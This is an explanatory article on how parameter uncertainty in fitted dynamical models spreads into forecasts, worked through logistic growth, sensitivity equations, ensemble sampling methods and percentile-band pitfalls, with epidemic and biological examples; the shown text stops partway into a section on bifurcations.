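# Parameter uncertainty in simulated forecasts: why a model that fits well can predict wildly different futures

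## Fitting a model of change and running it forward

Many forecasts come from a model of how something changes over time, such as a fish stock, an epidemic, the pressure in an oil reservoir, or the output of an economy. The forecaster writes equations for the change, chooses the numbers in them (the parameters, or coefficients) so that the model matches past data, and then runs the model beyond the last observation. Past data determine the parameters only to within a margin of error. Two versions of the same model, both with parameters inside that margin, can match the past almost equally well and then diverge.

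Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection under lockdown to Spain's daily number of active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model followed the reported curve reasonably well. They then ran it forward with the whole range of parameter values compatible with the data, rather than just the best values. The 95 percent range ran from an epidemic that flattened out to one that kept growing exponentially. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26 percent of runs and only slowed it in the rest. Infections did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the last data point, so the peak doesn't prove that the optimistic parameter values were right.

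### State, parameters and a rule of change

Such a model is a dynamical system: a rule, as Sale, Bülte and colleagues put it in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), that determines how a state evolves over time. The state is whatever the model tracks, such as a population. The parameters are the fixed numbers in the rule. For a population that starts small and gradually runs out of room, a simple rule in yearly steps is

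$$u_{t+1} = u_t + r\,u_t\left(1 - \frac{u_t}{K}\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the population in year $t$, $r$ is its growth rate when it is small, and $K$ is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. With $r = 0.5$ and $K = 1{,}000$, a population of 10 grows by 0.5 × 10 × 0.99, or 4.95, to 14.95. Putting 14.95 back into the rule gives about 22.3 for the following year, and repeating this step year after year produces a trajectory.

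The same idea works without steps. The differential equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = r\,u\left(1 - \frac{u}{K}\right)$$

gives the speed of growth at every instant, and its solution is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $K$. This is the logistic equation, and Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, use it and its relatives for cells multiplying in a dish. (It runs a little ahead of the yearly rule, since growth compounds within the year.)

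Two versions of the logistic equation reproduce the Spanish puzzle in miniature. Both start with 10 individuals, but version A has $r = 0.50$ and $K = 1{,}000$, while version B has $r = 0.49$ and $K = 2{,}000$.

| Year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 109.6 | 110.1 |
| 10 | 600 | 806 |
| 20 | 996 | 1,978 |

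Over the first five years, the versions differ by at most about 1.3 percent. A biologist whose counts are off by a few percent cannot tell from those counts which version is right, but one population ends up twice as large as the other.

Models used in practice usually have more terms. In *Prediction in ecology*, Dietze writes a general rule in which next year's state depends on this year's state, outside influences such as weather, the parameters, and a random "process error" that represents everything the equations leave out.

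### How the parameters get their values

Estimation starts from residuals, the gaps between the data points and the model's values at the same times. The method of least squares picks the parameters that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Most people meet it as the way to draw the best straight line through a scatter of points. Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson (2023), in *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*, carry the idea over to differential equations, where a computer solves the equations at trial values, measures the misfit and searches for better values. If some measurements are noisier than others, they should count for less. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, therefore divide each residual by the size of its measurement error before squaring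 it:

$$\chi^2(p) = \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - g(p, t_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the measurement at time $t_i$, $g(p, t_i)$ is the model's value for it at parameters $p$, and $\sigma_i$ is the measurement error.

There is a probabilistic reason for the squares. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability of the observed data if those parameters were true. When the measurement errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the parameters with the highest likelihood are exactly those with the smallest weighted sum of squares. Bayesian statisticians go a step further and multiply the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed about the parameters beforehand. The product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior distribution:

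$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto L(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters and $D$ for the data. The result is a whole population of parameter values, each as common as it is plausible. A computer can draw many sets from it and run the model once with each. The trajectories together form an ensemble, and the distance between them at a given date is the spread. Castro and colleagues obtained their 26 percent from a posterior of this kind.

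Those who prefer a single best value attach a standard error to it, which is roughly the amount by which the estimate would vary if one could collect the data over and over again. An estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01 corresponds to a 95 percent interval of about 0.48 to 0.52. With several parameters, one standard error for each is not enough, because the errors tend to move together. In the table above, a slightly lower $r$ makes up for a much higher $K$. The covariance matrix records this:

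$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{Var}(r) & \mathrm{Cov}(r,K) \\ \mathrm{Cov}(r,K) & \mathrm{Var}(K) \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal holds the squares of the standard errors. The off-diagonal entry is negative when an overestimate of $r$ usually comes with an underestimate of $K$. Drawing the two parameters separately ignores this relationship and will sometimes pair $r = 0.50$ with $K = 2{,}000$. That pair gives 115 individuals in year 5, about 5 percent more than version A, so the ensemble will include trajectories that do not fit the past.

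The covariance matrix is an approximation. Wieland and colleagues point out that the usual way of computing it gives accurate intervals for linear regression but can give misleading ones for differential equations, where the true interval may be lopsided. Five years of counts around 110 are enough to rule out a carrying capacity of 150 but may not be enough to rule out one of 20,000.

### Matching data, predicting the next point, running free

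In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it. It describes only the part of the past that those data cover.

A one-step prediction starts from the last measured value and goes one data point ahead. When the next measurement arrives, the forecaster starts again from the new value, so errors don't build up.

A free-run simulation starts once and then uses its own output as the input to each later step, with no correction from data. Any forecast more than one step ahead has to run this way, because the measurements that could correct it do not exist yet.

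Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, a guide for engineers, remark that even a very simple linear model can often make good one-step predictions if the measurements come fast enough, because hardly anything changes between one measurement and the next. Good simulations are much harder to get, and a simulation model can even become unstable. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* adds that one-step predictions make a model's own features hard to recognise, because the model moves only one step from measured data. A high score for one-step prediction is therefore weak evidence about a twenty-step forecast, so modellers also try free runs over stretches of the past.

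### Where the error in a forecast comes from

Sale and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty and illustrate them with a damped pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed of rotation.

The starting point may be uncertain. Small differences in it shrink if the pendulum starts close to rest, but on the border between swinging back and going over the top, they determine which the pendulum does. Random shocks, or process noise, such as gusts of air, can also keep pushing the pendulum about. Observation may be partial, as when someone measures only the angle and must infer the speed from successive angles. Parameters, such as the strength of the damping, may be uncertain. Finally, the model's structure, meaning the equations themselves, may be wrong. The equations may have the wrong form, lack a variable, ignore delays or outside forcing, or misdescribe how the measurements relate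 to the state.

A wrong parameter, a wrong starting point and random shocks each affect a forecast differently. A clock set five minutes fast stays five minutes fast, and a clock jogged at random gains a little one day and loses a little the next, but a clock that runs 1 percent fast gains more than fourteen minutes every day. Sale and colleagues explain that a starting error enters once and the model's dynamics then transform it, while shocks enter independently at each instant and a wrong parameter pushes on the trajectory in the same way at every instant. Dietze remarks that parameter error "behaves like a bias", because it does not average out. In weather forecasting, *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) splits a run's error into the starting error carried forward, the accumulated random disturbances, and the effect of a single parameter error held fixed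 throughout.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as drifting at a constant rate, with a random shock each year. An error in the estimated rate adds the same amount to the forecast error every year, while the shocks partly cancel each other out.

Sale and colleagues argue that the starting point often has the most influence on a forecast over short horizons, because its effects have not had time to fade. Over intermediate horizons, shocks build up and gaps in observation begin to matter more. Over long horizons, parameters and structure tend to matter most because they determine the attractor, the state or set of states into which the system eventually settles. By then, the effects of the starting point and the particular shocks have largely faded.

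This argument is based on how such systems work, not on a measured comparison, and it has exceptions. In one exception, from the same paper, Sale and colleagues released 60 simulated pendulums from one starting point, each with a different damping drawn from a plausible range. The trajectories spread out and then converged, because every pendulum ends up hanging at rest whatever its damping. Similarly, an error in the logistic equation's $r$ changes when the population approaches its final size but not the size itself, whereas an error in $K$ stays in the forecast permanently.

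The effect of a starting error also depends on the system's stability. Dietze shows that the error dies away in a system that pulls nearby states together and grows exponentially in one that drives them apart, where it soon outweighs every other source of uncertainty. The atmosphere is unstable in this way, so weather services put enormous effort into measuring its present state. The ordering by horizon is even less clear in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially. A review also titled *Predictability* reports that in these systems, a small error in the law governing how a system changes has much the same effect as a small error in the starting point.

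For a chaotic system, then, the claim about long horizons holds better for the range of states (climate) than for the state on a given day (weather). Climate projections follow the pattern. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* describes projections of winter rainfall in south-east England in which natural variability and the step from global to regional scale account for most of the uncertainty in the 2020s, while uncertainty about the model dominates at longer lead times.

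The sources of error ranked differently again in a small test by Dietze. Dietze fitted a simple linear model to 16 days of measurements of the carbon passing between a Michigan forest and the air, then forecast the next 16 days in half-hour steps. The starting error faded quickly, as it should in a stable system, but process error dominated from early on and parameter error showed no upward trend. Process error had a considerably smaller share in the forecast of total carbon over the whole period, because much of it was random and cancelled out. Which source matters most therefore depends on the quantity being forecast as well as on the horizon.

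### Unidentified and misspecified models

A fitted model is misidentified if its coefficients or its equations differ from those of the process that produced the data. These two faults need separate names because they have different remedies.

A parameter is unidentified when the data do not determine its value. Sometimes no amount of data could, as in Murphy and colleagues' example of two parameters that affect the output only through their product, so that doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Wieland and colleagues call this structural non-identifiability. It makes the parameters hard to interpret but is fairly harmless for forecasting the measured quantity, since the rival versions give the same output at all times. The Spanish puzzle comes from practical non-identifiability, where different values do lead to different trajectories but the measurements so far are too few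 or too noisy to tell them apart. Wieland and colleagues count a parameter as practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite, which enough additional data can ensure. The Spanish parameters may well have met that criterion, but a finite interval can still be far too wide for a forecast.

*A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves* models a wave of cases as the sum of smaller, overlapping outbreaks. Different sets of these outbreaks can add up to the same observed wave but imply different forecasts.

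A model is misspecified when its equations cannot reproduce the real process at any parameter values. An estimate from such a model can have a small standard error and still be wrong. Browning and colleagues generated artificial data from one growth equation and fitted a slightly different one to them. The fit was excellent and the estimated growth rate had a narrow margin of error, but the estimate changed with the initial number of cells, even though the true rate was the same throughout.

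More data help with an unidentified parameter, but it is less clear whether they help when the equations are wrong. Sale and colleagues hold that neither a single model nor additional data can show which model is right. Browning and colleagues are more hopeful and say that patterns in the residuals, or a check against enough fresh data, can expose misspecification. Both can be right, because data may show that a model is wrong without showing what should replace it. To show even that, the data must come from conditions in which the model fails. Sale and colleagues' pendulum is an example. For most of its motion, friction that grows with speed and friction of constant strength give nearly indistinguishable curves. They differ near rest, where constant friction stops the pendulum and friction that grows with speed slows it without ever quite stopping it. Years of data on the large swings alone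 might therefore not show which kind of friction is acting.

The remedies can also conflict. When there are too few data to estimate all the parameters, the usual advice is to simplify the model, for example by fixing one parameter at a conventional value. Browning and colleagues warn that this narrows the margins of error but can make the equations wrong, producing a wrong forecast with too little uncertainty.

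## From a coefficient's standard error to a spread of trajectories

Suppose a model's equations are right and only its parameters are uncertain. A forecaster can use calculus to work out how a tiny change in a parameter alters the trajectory, or can run an ensemble of simulations with different parameter values. Calculus is quicker and shows why errors grow or fade, but the ensemble still works when the errors are too large for calculus.

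### The sensitivity equation

Write $x(t)$ for the state and $\theta$ for a parameter, and let the model be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, \theta)$$

The sensitivity $S(t) = \partial x(t)/\partial\theta$ is the change in the state at time $t$ per unit change in the parameter. If $S$ is 40 at some date, raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises the state at that date by about 0.4.

To find out how $S$ changes over time, differentiate both sides of the model with respect to $\theta$. The left side becomes $dS/dt$ once the order of the two derivatives is swapped. On the right, $\theta$ affects $f$ directly and also through $x$, which itself depends on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

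$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,S + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}, \qquad S(0) = 0$$

The term $\partial f/\partial\theta$ is the new error that a wrong parameter adds to the state at every instant. The term $(\partial f/\partial x)\,S$ makes the error that has already built up grow if $\partial f/\partial x$ is positive and shrink if it is negative. $S$ starts at zero because every run begins from the same state, whatever the parameter. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes that if the starting state does depend on the parameter, $S$ starts instead at the derivative of that state with respect to the parameter.

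A computer solves this equation alongside the model, because $S$ depends on the current value of $x$. With $n$ state variables and $p$ parameters, $S$ is a table of $n$ rows and $p$ columns, which adds $np$ equations. Ingalls and Sauro point out in *Sensitivity Analysis of Stoichiometric Networks* that the only added difficulty is having more equations to solve, since the model's own equations don't involve $S$.

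For small errors, a trajectory run with $\theta$ instead of the best estimate $\hat\theta$ is off by about $S(\theta - \hat\theta)$. The variance of the state then follows from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the parameters:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,x(t) \approx S\,\Sigma\,S^{\mathsf T}$$

where $S^{\mathsf T}$ is $S$ with its rows and columns exchanged. With one state variable and two parameters, $a$ and $b$, this is

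$$\mathrm{Var}\,x \approx S_a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + S_b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + 2 S_a S_b\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance can add to the spread or cancel most of it, depending on the signs. Pant (2017), in *Information sensitivity functions to assess parameter information gain and identifiability*, also derives this formula, by assuming that the state and the parameters have a joint normal distribution and propagating it through the linearised model in small steps. If the parameters have independent errors with a variance of one, the covariance of the state is $SS^{\mathsf T}$. When the parameters are measured in their ordinary units, it becomes $S\Sigma S^{\mathsf T}$.

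### Errors that fade, persist or explode

In a stable system, $\partial f/\partial x$ is negative and old errors fade. Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, use the example of a hot object cooling in a room:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_a)$$

where $T$ is the object's temperature, $T_a$ is the room's and $k$ is the rate of heat loss. They start the object at 180 °C and generate eleven noisy measurements over 100 minutes. Their best estimates are 25.4 °C for the room, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 33, and 0.053 per minute for $k$, with an interval of 0.043 to 0.065.

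The uncertainties in $k$ and $T_a$ affect the forecast very differently. The sensitivity to $k$ is $-t\,(T(0) - T_a)\,e^{-kt}$, which grows in magnitude at first and then shrinks toward zero. With these estimates, an error of one standard error in $k$ shifts the forecast by about 6 degrees after 19 minutes, when the effect is largest, and by less than half a degree after 100 minutes. The sensitivity to $T_a$ is $1 - e^{-kt}$, which rises toward one, so if the room is 4 degrees warmer than estimated, the object ends up 4 degrees warmer than forecast.

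Ingalls and Sauro show more generally that when a network of chemical reactions has a stable equilibrium, the sensitivity to a parameter converges to the amount by which that parameter shifts the equilibrium. This is why an error in the logistic equation's $r$ fades but an error in $K$ stays.

In a neutral system, the state has no effect on its own rate of change, so old errors neither grow nor fade. For a quantity that rises at a constant rate $c$, the sensitivity equation reduces to $dS/dt = 1$, so $S = t$. An error in $c$ therefore adds the same amount to the forecast error each year, as it does for the logarithm of cost in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology.

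A frictionless pendulum is neutral in a less obvious way. If its position is $A\cos(\omega t)$, the sensitivity to the frequency $\omega$ is $-A\,t\sin(\omega t)$, which swings more and more widely over time, even though the position stays between $-A$ and $A$. Two pendulums whose frequencies differ by 1 percent are exactly out of step after about 50 swings, which is as far apart as they ever get. Ingalls and Sauro warn that sensitivities in oscillating systems need careful interpretation.

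In a chaotic system, $S$ grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. *Toward a chaotic adjoint for LES* (2017), a paper on simulating turbulent flow, explains that $S$ grows this way even though it starts at zero, because the fresh error $\partial f/\partial\theta$ almost always has some component along the direction where trajectories separate fastest, and any such component starts the exponential growth. Sale and colleagues describe the same process in discrete time, where the sensitivity builds up through products of the model's step-by-step derivatives.

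The linear approximation soon becomes useless here. According to *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (2012), it can fail even in a moderately long simulation. One of the paper's examples is the Lorenz system, a small chaotic model of heat convection. The long-run average rate of convection should rise by about one unit for each unit increase in the parameter, but the usual sensitivity calculation gives an enormous number because it follows individual trajectories. These diverge exponentially for a while, even though their long-run averages barely change. The trajectories also stay within the system's attractor, so the spread of a real ensemble levels off while the linear estimate, $S\Sigma S^{\mathsf T}$, keeps growing.

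### Exponential growth in full

Exponential growth is simple enough to compare the linear approximation with the exact answer. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x, \qquad x(0) = 100$$

with an estimated rate of 0.05 per year and a standard error of 0.005. Here $\partial f/\partial x = r$ and $\partial f/\partial r = x$, so the sensitivity equation is $dS/dt = rS + x$, and its solution is

$$S(t) = t\,x(t)$$

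The relative error, $S/x$ times the error in $r$, therefore grows in proportion to time. One standard error in the rate changes the state by about 10 percent after 20 years and about 50 percent after 100.

The exact distribution is also easy to find. Since $\log x = \log 100 + rt$, a normally distributed $r$ makes the logarithm of $x$ normally distributed as well, with a standard deviation of $0.005\,t$. The 95 percent range is

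$$100\,\exp\left(0.05\,t \pm 1.96 \times 0.005\,t\right)$$

| Year | Median | Mean | Exact 95% range | Range from the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 272 | 273 | 223 to 331 | 219 to 325 |
| 50 | 1,218 | 1,257 | 746 to 1,989 | 621 to 1,815 |
| 100 | 14,800 | 16,800 | 5,600 to 39,500 | 300 to 29,400 |
| 200 | 2.2 million | 3.6 million | 310,000 to 15.6 million | −2.1 million to 6.5 million |

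The top of the range is about one and a half times the bottom after 20 years, seven times after 100 and fifty times after 200. The range widens this much even though the standard error stays the same throughout, at only a tenth of the estimate.

The linear approximation is good at year 20 but bad at year 100. Its lower limit at year 100 is 300, which would require a growth rate of 0.011, almost eight standard errors below the estimate, and a couple of years later the lower limit turns negative. The approximation gives a symmetrical range around the best-fit trajectory, whereas the true range extends much further upwards than downwards. In this case the solution is to apply the formula to $\log x$, whose sensitivity to $r$ is exactly $t$, and then convert the limits back. Few models have a scale on which the approximation is exact, but taking logarithms often helps when the state can't be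 negative.

The lopsidedness also separates the mean from the median. Take two growth rates one standard error on either side of the estimate, 0.045 and 0.055. At year 100 they give about 9,000 and 24,500. The faster trajectory is 9,600 above the median, while the slower one is only 5,800 below it, so their average is too high to be typical. For the whole ensemble,

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 t^2\right)$$

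where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the rate. The ratio is 1.13 at year 100 and 1.65 at year 200, by which time only 31 percent of the trajectories are above the mean.

Every trajectory in the ensemble grows at a constant rate, but the mean grows at a rate of $r + \sigma^2 t$, which rises from 5 percent at the start to 5.25 percent at year 100 and 5.5 percent at year 200. The acceleration comes entirely from averaging, because the fastest trajectories make up a growing share of the total. Someone who saw only the mean might conclude that the model predicts accelerating growth. The mean doesn't describe a typical future, though it is still the right number for some purposes, such as estimating an insurer's expected costs.

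### The simulation recipe

For most models, there is no exact formula, so forecasters simulate:

1. Draw one complete set of parameters from their joint distribution. If the starting state is uncertain, draw it in the same step, since it usually comes from the same data and its error may be correlated with theirs.
2. Run the model from the start to the last forecast date, keeping those parameters fixed.
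3. At every step of the run, add a new random shock of the size that the fitted model implies.
4. Repeat this several hundred or several thousand times.
5. Summarise the trajectories, for example by the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each date.

The parameters should stay fixed during a run because an error in the estimated growth rate affects every year of the forecast. Drawing a new rate each year would treat that error as a series of temporary shocks. In the example above, high and low rates would then mostly cancel out, and the 95 percent range at year 100 would shrink from 5,600–39,500 to about 13,500–16,400.

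Simulations also need to include real shocks, which at first often matter more than the error in the parameter. Suppose that growth also varies at random by 5 percentage points from year to year. After $t$ years, the shocks have added $0.0025\,t$ to the variance of $\log x$, while the error in the rate has added $0.000025\,t^2$. The shocks contribute five times as much as the parameter at year 20, and the two are equal at year 100, when including the shocks widens the range to about 3,700–59,300. With shocks of this size, it takes 100 years of data to estimate the average growth rate with a standard error of 0.005. In this model, the error in the rate overtakes the shocks when the forecast becomes longer than the data record.

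A forecast of a future measurement, rather than of the state itself, also needs to include measurement error. Otherwise a good model will seem to fail whenever noise pushes a data point outside the forecast range.

The number of runs needed depends on the summary. With 1,000 runs, 25 lie beyond each end of the 95 percent range, but with 200 runs only 5 do, and the limits will vary noticeably if the forecaster repeats the exercise. Van Mourik, ter Braak and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction uncertainty assessment of a systems biology model*, used 1,000 draws for each model and varied the number to check that their results were stable.

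When the starting state and the parameters are both uncertain, running a separate ensemble for each and adding the results may not work. Sale and colleagues point out that the possible starting states evolve differently under each parameter value, so the two effects don't separate cleanly.

### Where the draws come from

The recipe assumes that the forecaster has a distribution to draw from. The quickest to sample is a normal distribution centred on the best estimate, with the estimated covariance matrix. Because each draw goes through the full model, this method avoids one of the two approximations in $S\Sigma S^{\mathsf T}$. It still assumes that the plausible parameters are spread symmetrically around the best estimate. If the estimated carrying capacity is 2,000 with a standard error of 1,500, about 9 percent of the draws will be negative. *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in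 Universal Differential Equations* (2024) adds that the method is unsuitable when a plateau of parameter values fits equally well, because the covariance matrix comes from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, and the likelihood has no curvature along a plateau.

Van Mourik and colleagues tested the fully linear method on a small model of a gene that regulates itself. They fitted two parameters to ten simulated measurements, most of them at high protein concentrations, where one of the parameters has almost no effect. They then made three forecasts with each of 1,000 posterior draws and compared the trajectories with those from the true parameters. For 95 percent of the draws, the trajectory typically differed from the true one by a factor of at most about 19 when the concentration started low, 1.1 when it started very high, and 2.3 when it started low but a strong outside signal drove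 it. The linear method greatly overestimated the uncertainty in both forecasts that started at a low concentration.

The same parameter uncertainty produced one nearly useless forecast and one excellent one. Van Mourik and colleagues found the same pattern when they made many forecasts with each of six published models of cell biology. Within every model, their measure of forecast uncertainty, which is based on squared logarithmic gaps, varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They conclude that a fitted model has no single level of predictive uncertainty, and that modellers have to work out the uncertainty of each forecast separately.

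The bootstrap refits the model many times instead of assuming that the parameters follow a normal distribution. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) describes the parametric bootstrap. The forecaster adds random measurement errors of the estimated size to the fitted trajectory, which creates an artificial data set, and fits the model again. The forecaster repeats this 200 to 500 times and runs the model forward with each resulting set of parameters. The cloud of parameter sets can be lopsided or curved, and it automatically includes correlations between the parameters.

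The bootstrap requires a complete new fit for every draw. Some fits may stop at a poor solution and add a misleading trajectory to the ensemble. The bootstrap also works poorly with unidentified parameters, because the fitting program can stop almost anywhere along a flat ridge of equally good values, and the stopping point may depend on where it started. Because the artificial data come from the fitted model, they also reproduce any mistake in its equations.

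Posterior sampling usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter values. At each step the computer proposes a move to new values. It always accepts the move if the new values are more probable than the current ones. If they are less probable, it accepts with a probability equal to the new values' posterior probability divided by that of the current values. After an early stretch that the modeller discards, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk may be slow, but van Mourik and colleagues stress that it only has to be done once. Any forecast from the model then takes one run per draw, and they recommend that modellers publish about 1,000 draws along with their equations.

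When the posterior has several separate peaks or long, thin ridges, the MCMC walk may never reach some of the plausible values. The long-run forecast can also depend on which of several neutral-looking priors the modeller picks. Suppose that some counts fit every carrying capacity between 1,000 and 20,000 equally well. A prior that spreads its probability evenly over that range gives a median draw of 10,500, while one that spreads it evenly over the logarithm of carrying capacity gives a median of about 4,500.

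Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, avoid drawing parameters altogether. Their method, prediction profile likelihood, starts from a possible value $z$ of the forecast and looks for the parameters that fit the data best among all those that lead to $z$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z) = \max_{\theta:\,F(\theta) = z}\ \log L(D \mid \theta)$$

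Here $F(\theta)$ is the model's forecast with parameters $\theta$. A forecast $z$ is implausible if even the best-fitting parameters that produce it fit the data much worse than the overall best fit. A 95 percent interval contains every $z$ for which twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84. In the growth example, a forecast of 39,500 at year 100 requires a rate of 0.0598. That rate is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so 39,500 is at the edge of the interval.

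The method can also reveal that a forecast has no upper limit. Kreutz and colleagues simulated a substance A that turns into B, which turns into C, and assumed that an experimenter can measure only C. Measurements spread over 100 time units gave finite intervals for A and B. When they took the same number of measurements in the first 20 units, while C was still rising, the intervals became infinite because the data no longer determined the total amount of material. A random sample of parameters would still have given a finite range, since the largest of 1,000 draws is always finite.

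The method takes a lot of computing time because each forecast quantity at each date needs its own series of constrained optimisations, which are numerically difficult. The threshold of 3.84 is also an approximation derived for large data sets. When Kreutz and colleagues checked it on 100 simulated data sets, the intervals for A and B were slightly too wide, and they corrected this with a threshold obtained by simulation. The method also gives intervals rather than trajectories, so to find the likely size of an epidemic's peak, for example, the forecaster would have to make the peak the forecast quantity and start again.

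In *Profile-Wise Analysis*, Simpson and Maclaren (2023) vary one or two parameters at a time, refit the others, run the model forward with each resulting parameter set, and then combine the prediction bands. This takes less computation than exploring all the parameters together, and it shows how much each parameter contributes to the uncertainty.

No method is best for every model. In 2023 Villaverde and colleagues compared four methods on problems of increasing size, and *Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Biological Systems* (Portela, Banga and Matabuena, 2024) summarises the results. The method based on the curvature of the likelihood was unreliable. Prediction profile likelihood became too slow when there were many forecasts to assess. Bayesian sampling did well on the simpler problems but had trouble converging in the most complex ones. Ensembles of well-fitting parameter sets worked better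 on large models, although the theory behind them is weaker.

For a small model, posterior sampling is a sensible default if the modeller tries more than one prior. Prediction profile likelihood is a good check on a few important numbers, particularly when some parameters may be unidentified.

### Why the draws must be joint

Publications often report each coefficient with its standard error but not the covariances. A reader simulating the model may then draw each coefficient independently, and the result can be badly wrong.

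Consider a population that grows at the rate $a - b$, where $a$ is the birth rate and $b$ is the death rate. Each has a standard error of 0.02, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. A high correlation is natural here, since yearly counts reveal the difference between births and deaths much more clearly than either one. The variance of the growth rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = 0.02^2 + 0.02^2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.02^2 = 0.00004$$

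so its standard error is about 0.0063, less than a third of that of either coefficient. After 50 years, the 95 percent range extends a factor of $\exp(1.96 \times 0.0063 \times 50)$, or about 1.9, either side of the median.

Drawing the birth and death rates independently ignores their covariance. The standard error of the growth rate rises to 0.028, and the 95 percent range becomes a factor of 16 either way. Most of this spread is spurious because it comes from pairs of rates that fit the data badly. For example, a birth rate that is 0.02 too high and a death rate that is 0.02 too low put the growth rate more than six standard errors from its estimate, using the standard error that includes the covariance. Over 20 years of past data, this pair would overshoot by a factor of 2.2. A forecaster can catch the mistake by also running the ensemble over the period of the data, where trajectories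 from proper draws should stay close to the observations.

Independent draws can also make the spread too narrow. If growth depended on the sum $a + b$, such as births plus immigration, the same correlation would make the errors reinforce each other. The correct range would be a factor of about 48 in either direction, but independent draws would again give 16.

Correlations this strong occur in practice. Varner (2026), in *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, fitted ten rate constants in a model of blood clotting to simulated data with known true values. Some pairs of constants in the resulting ensemble had correlations as strong as −0.93, because a faster reaction in one place could make up for a slower one elsewhere. One constant was off by a factor of five. Even so, the ensemble's average forecast of peak thrombin, the enzyme that forms the clot, was within 7 percent of the truth under conditions left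 out of the fit. Shuffling the constants between parameter sets would have destroyed that accuracy, because the constants within each set compensate for one another.

Varner's test also shows a weakness of ensembles of well-fitting parameter sets. The 95 percent intervals covered the true timing of the clotting response but were too narrow to include the true peak. Varner selected the sets for how well they fitted the data, so an interval that contains 95 percent of their predictions need not have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

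### What percentile bands hide

Forecasters usually draw an ensemble as a shaded band between two percentiles, with a line for the median. To find these values, they rank the trajectories separately at each date. In the growth example without shocks, the trajectories never cross, so the upper edge of the band is itself a trajectory, the one with a growth rate of 0.0598. When trajectories do cross, the edges and the median combine values from different runs and may not resemble any single run.

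*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) shows how percentile bands can understate an epidemic's peak, using an imaginary island of one million people. The islanders know everything about an approaching virus except the date it will arrive. Their epidemiologists simulate the same outbreak with many starting dates and publish percentile bands, which lead the islanders to expect 2,000 to 3,000 infections at the peak. But every simulated outbreak peaks at more than 4,000. The bands are calculated separately for each date, and on any given date only a few curves are near their peak, so the peak values are extreme for that date and fall outside the band.

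The same thing happens with real forecasts. Juul and colleagues examined 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions from Denmark's 2020 COVID-19 forecasts, which assumed that people would stop social distancing. In 67 percent of the curves, the peak was above the 75th percentile for the day it occurred. A hospital that planned for the top of the band would have been too small in about two thirds of the simulations.

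Part of the problem is that a 95 percent band can mean two things. A point-wise band should contain the true value at any one date with 95 percent probability, while a curve-wise band should contain the entire trajectory with that probability. Simpson and Maclaren argue that the curve-wise guarantee is stronger and often more relevant. If the errors at ten dates were independent, a point-wise band would contain all ten true values only about 60 percent of the time. Errors from a wrong parameter are far from independent, so the band usually contains all ten more often than that, but how much more often depends on the model.

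Juul and colleagues suggest ranking whole curves instead. In one version, the computer picks a few dozen curves at random, marks the area they span, and gives a point to every curve in the ensemble that stays entirely inside it. After many rounds, the curves with the most points count as the most central, and the forecaster shades the area spanned by the top half. Another version ranks the curves by the height of their peaks.

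A planner worried about a specific outcome can count the trajectories in which it occurs instead of using the percentile band. In the Danish ensemble, fewer than 1 percent of trajectories had at least 400 new admissions a day for 40 days in a row. No percentile band could have provided that number, because it depends on each trajectory's values over consecutive days.

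## When plausible coefficients give different kinds of behaviour

An error in a coefficient can change the kind of behaviour a model predicts as well as its size. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a model's long-run behaviour changes in kind, for example from settling at a steady level to cycling for ever. If the coefficient's margin of error includes a bifurcation, some plausible values give a steady population and others a cycling one, and no single trajectory with a band around it can describe both. Sale and colleagues call the uncertainty near a bifurcation "qualitative rather than quantitative".

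### A coefficient close to one

One of the simplest bifurcations occurs in the rule

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t$$

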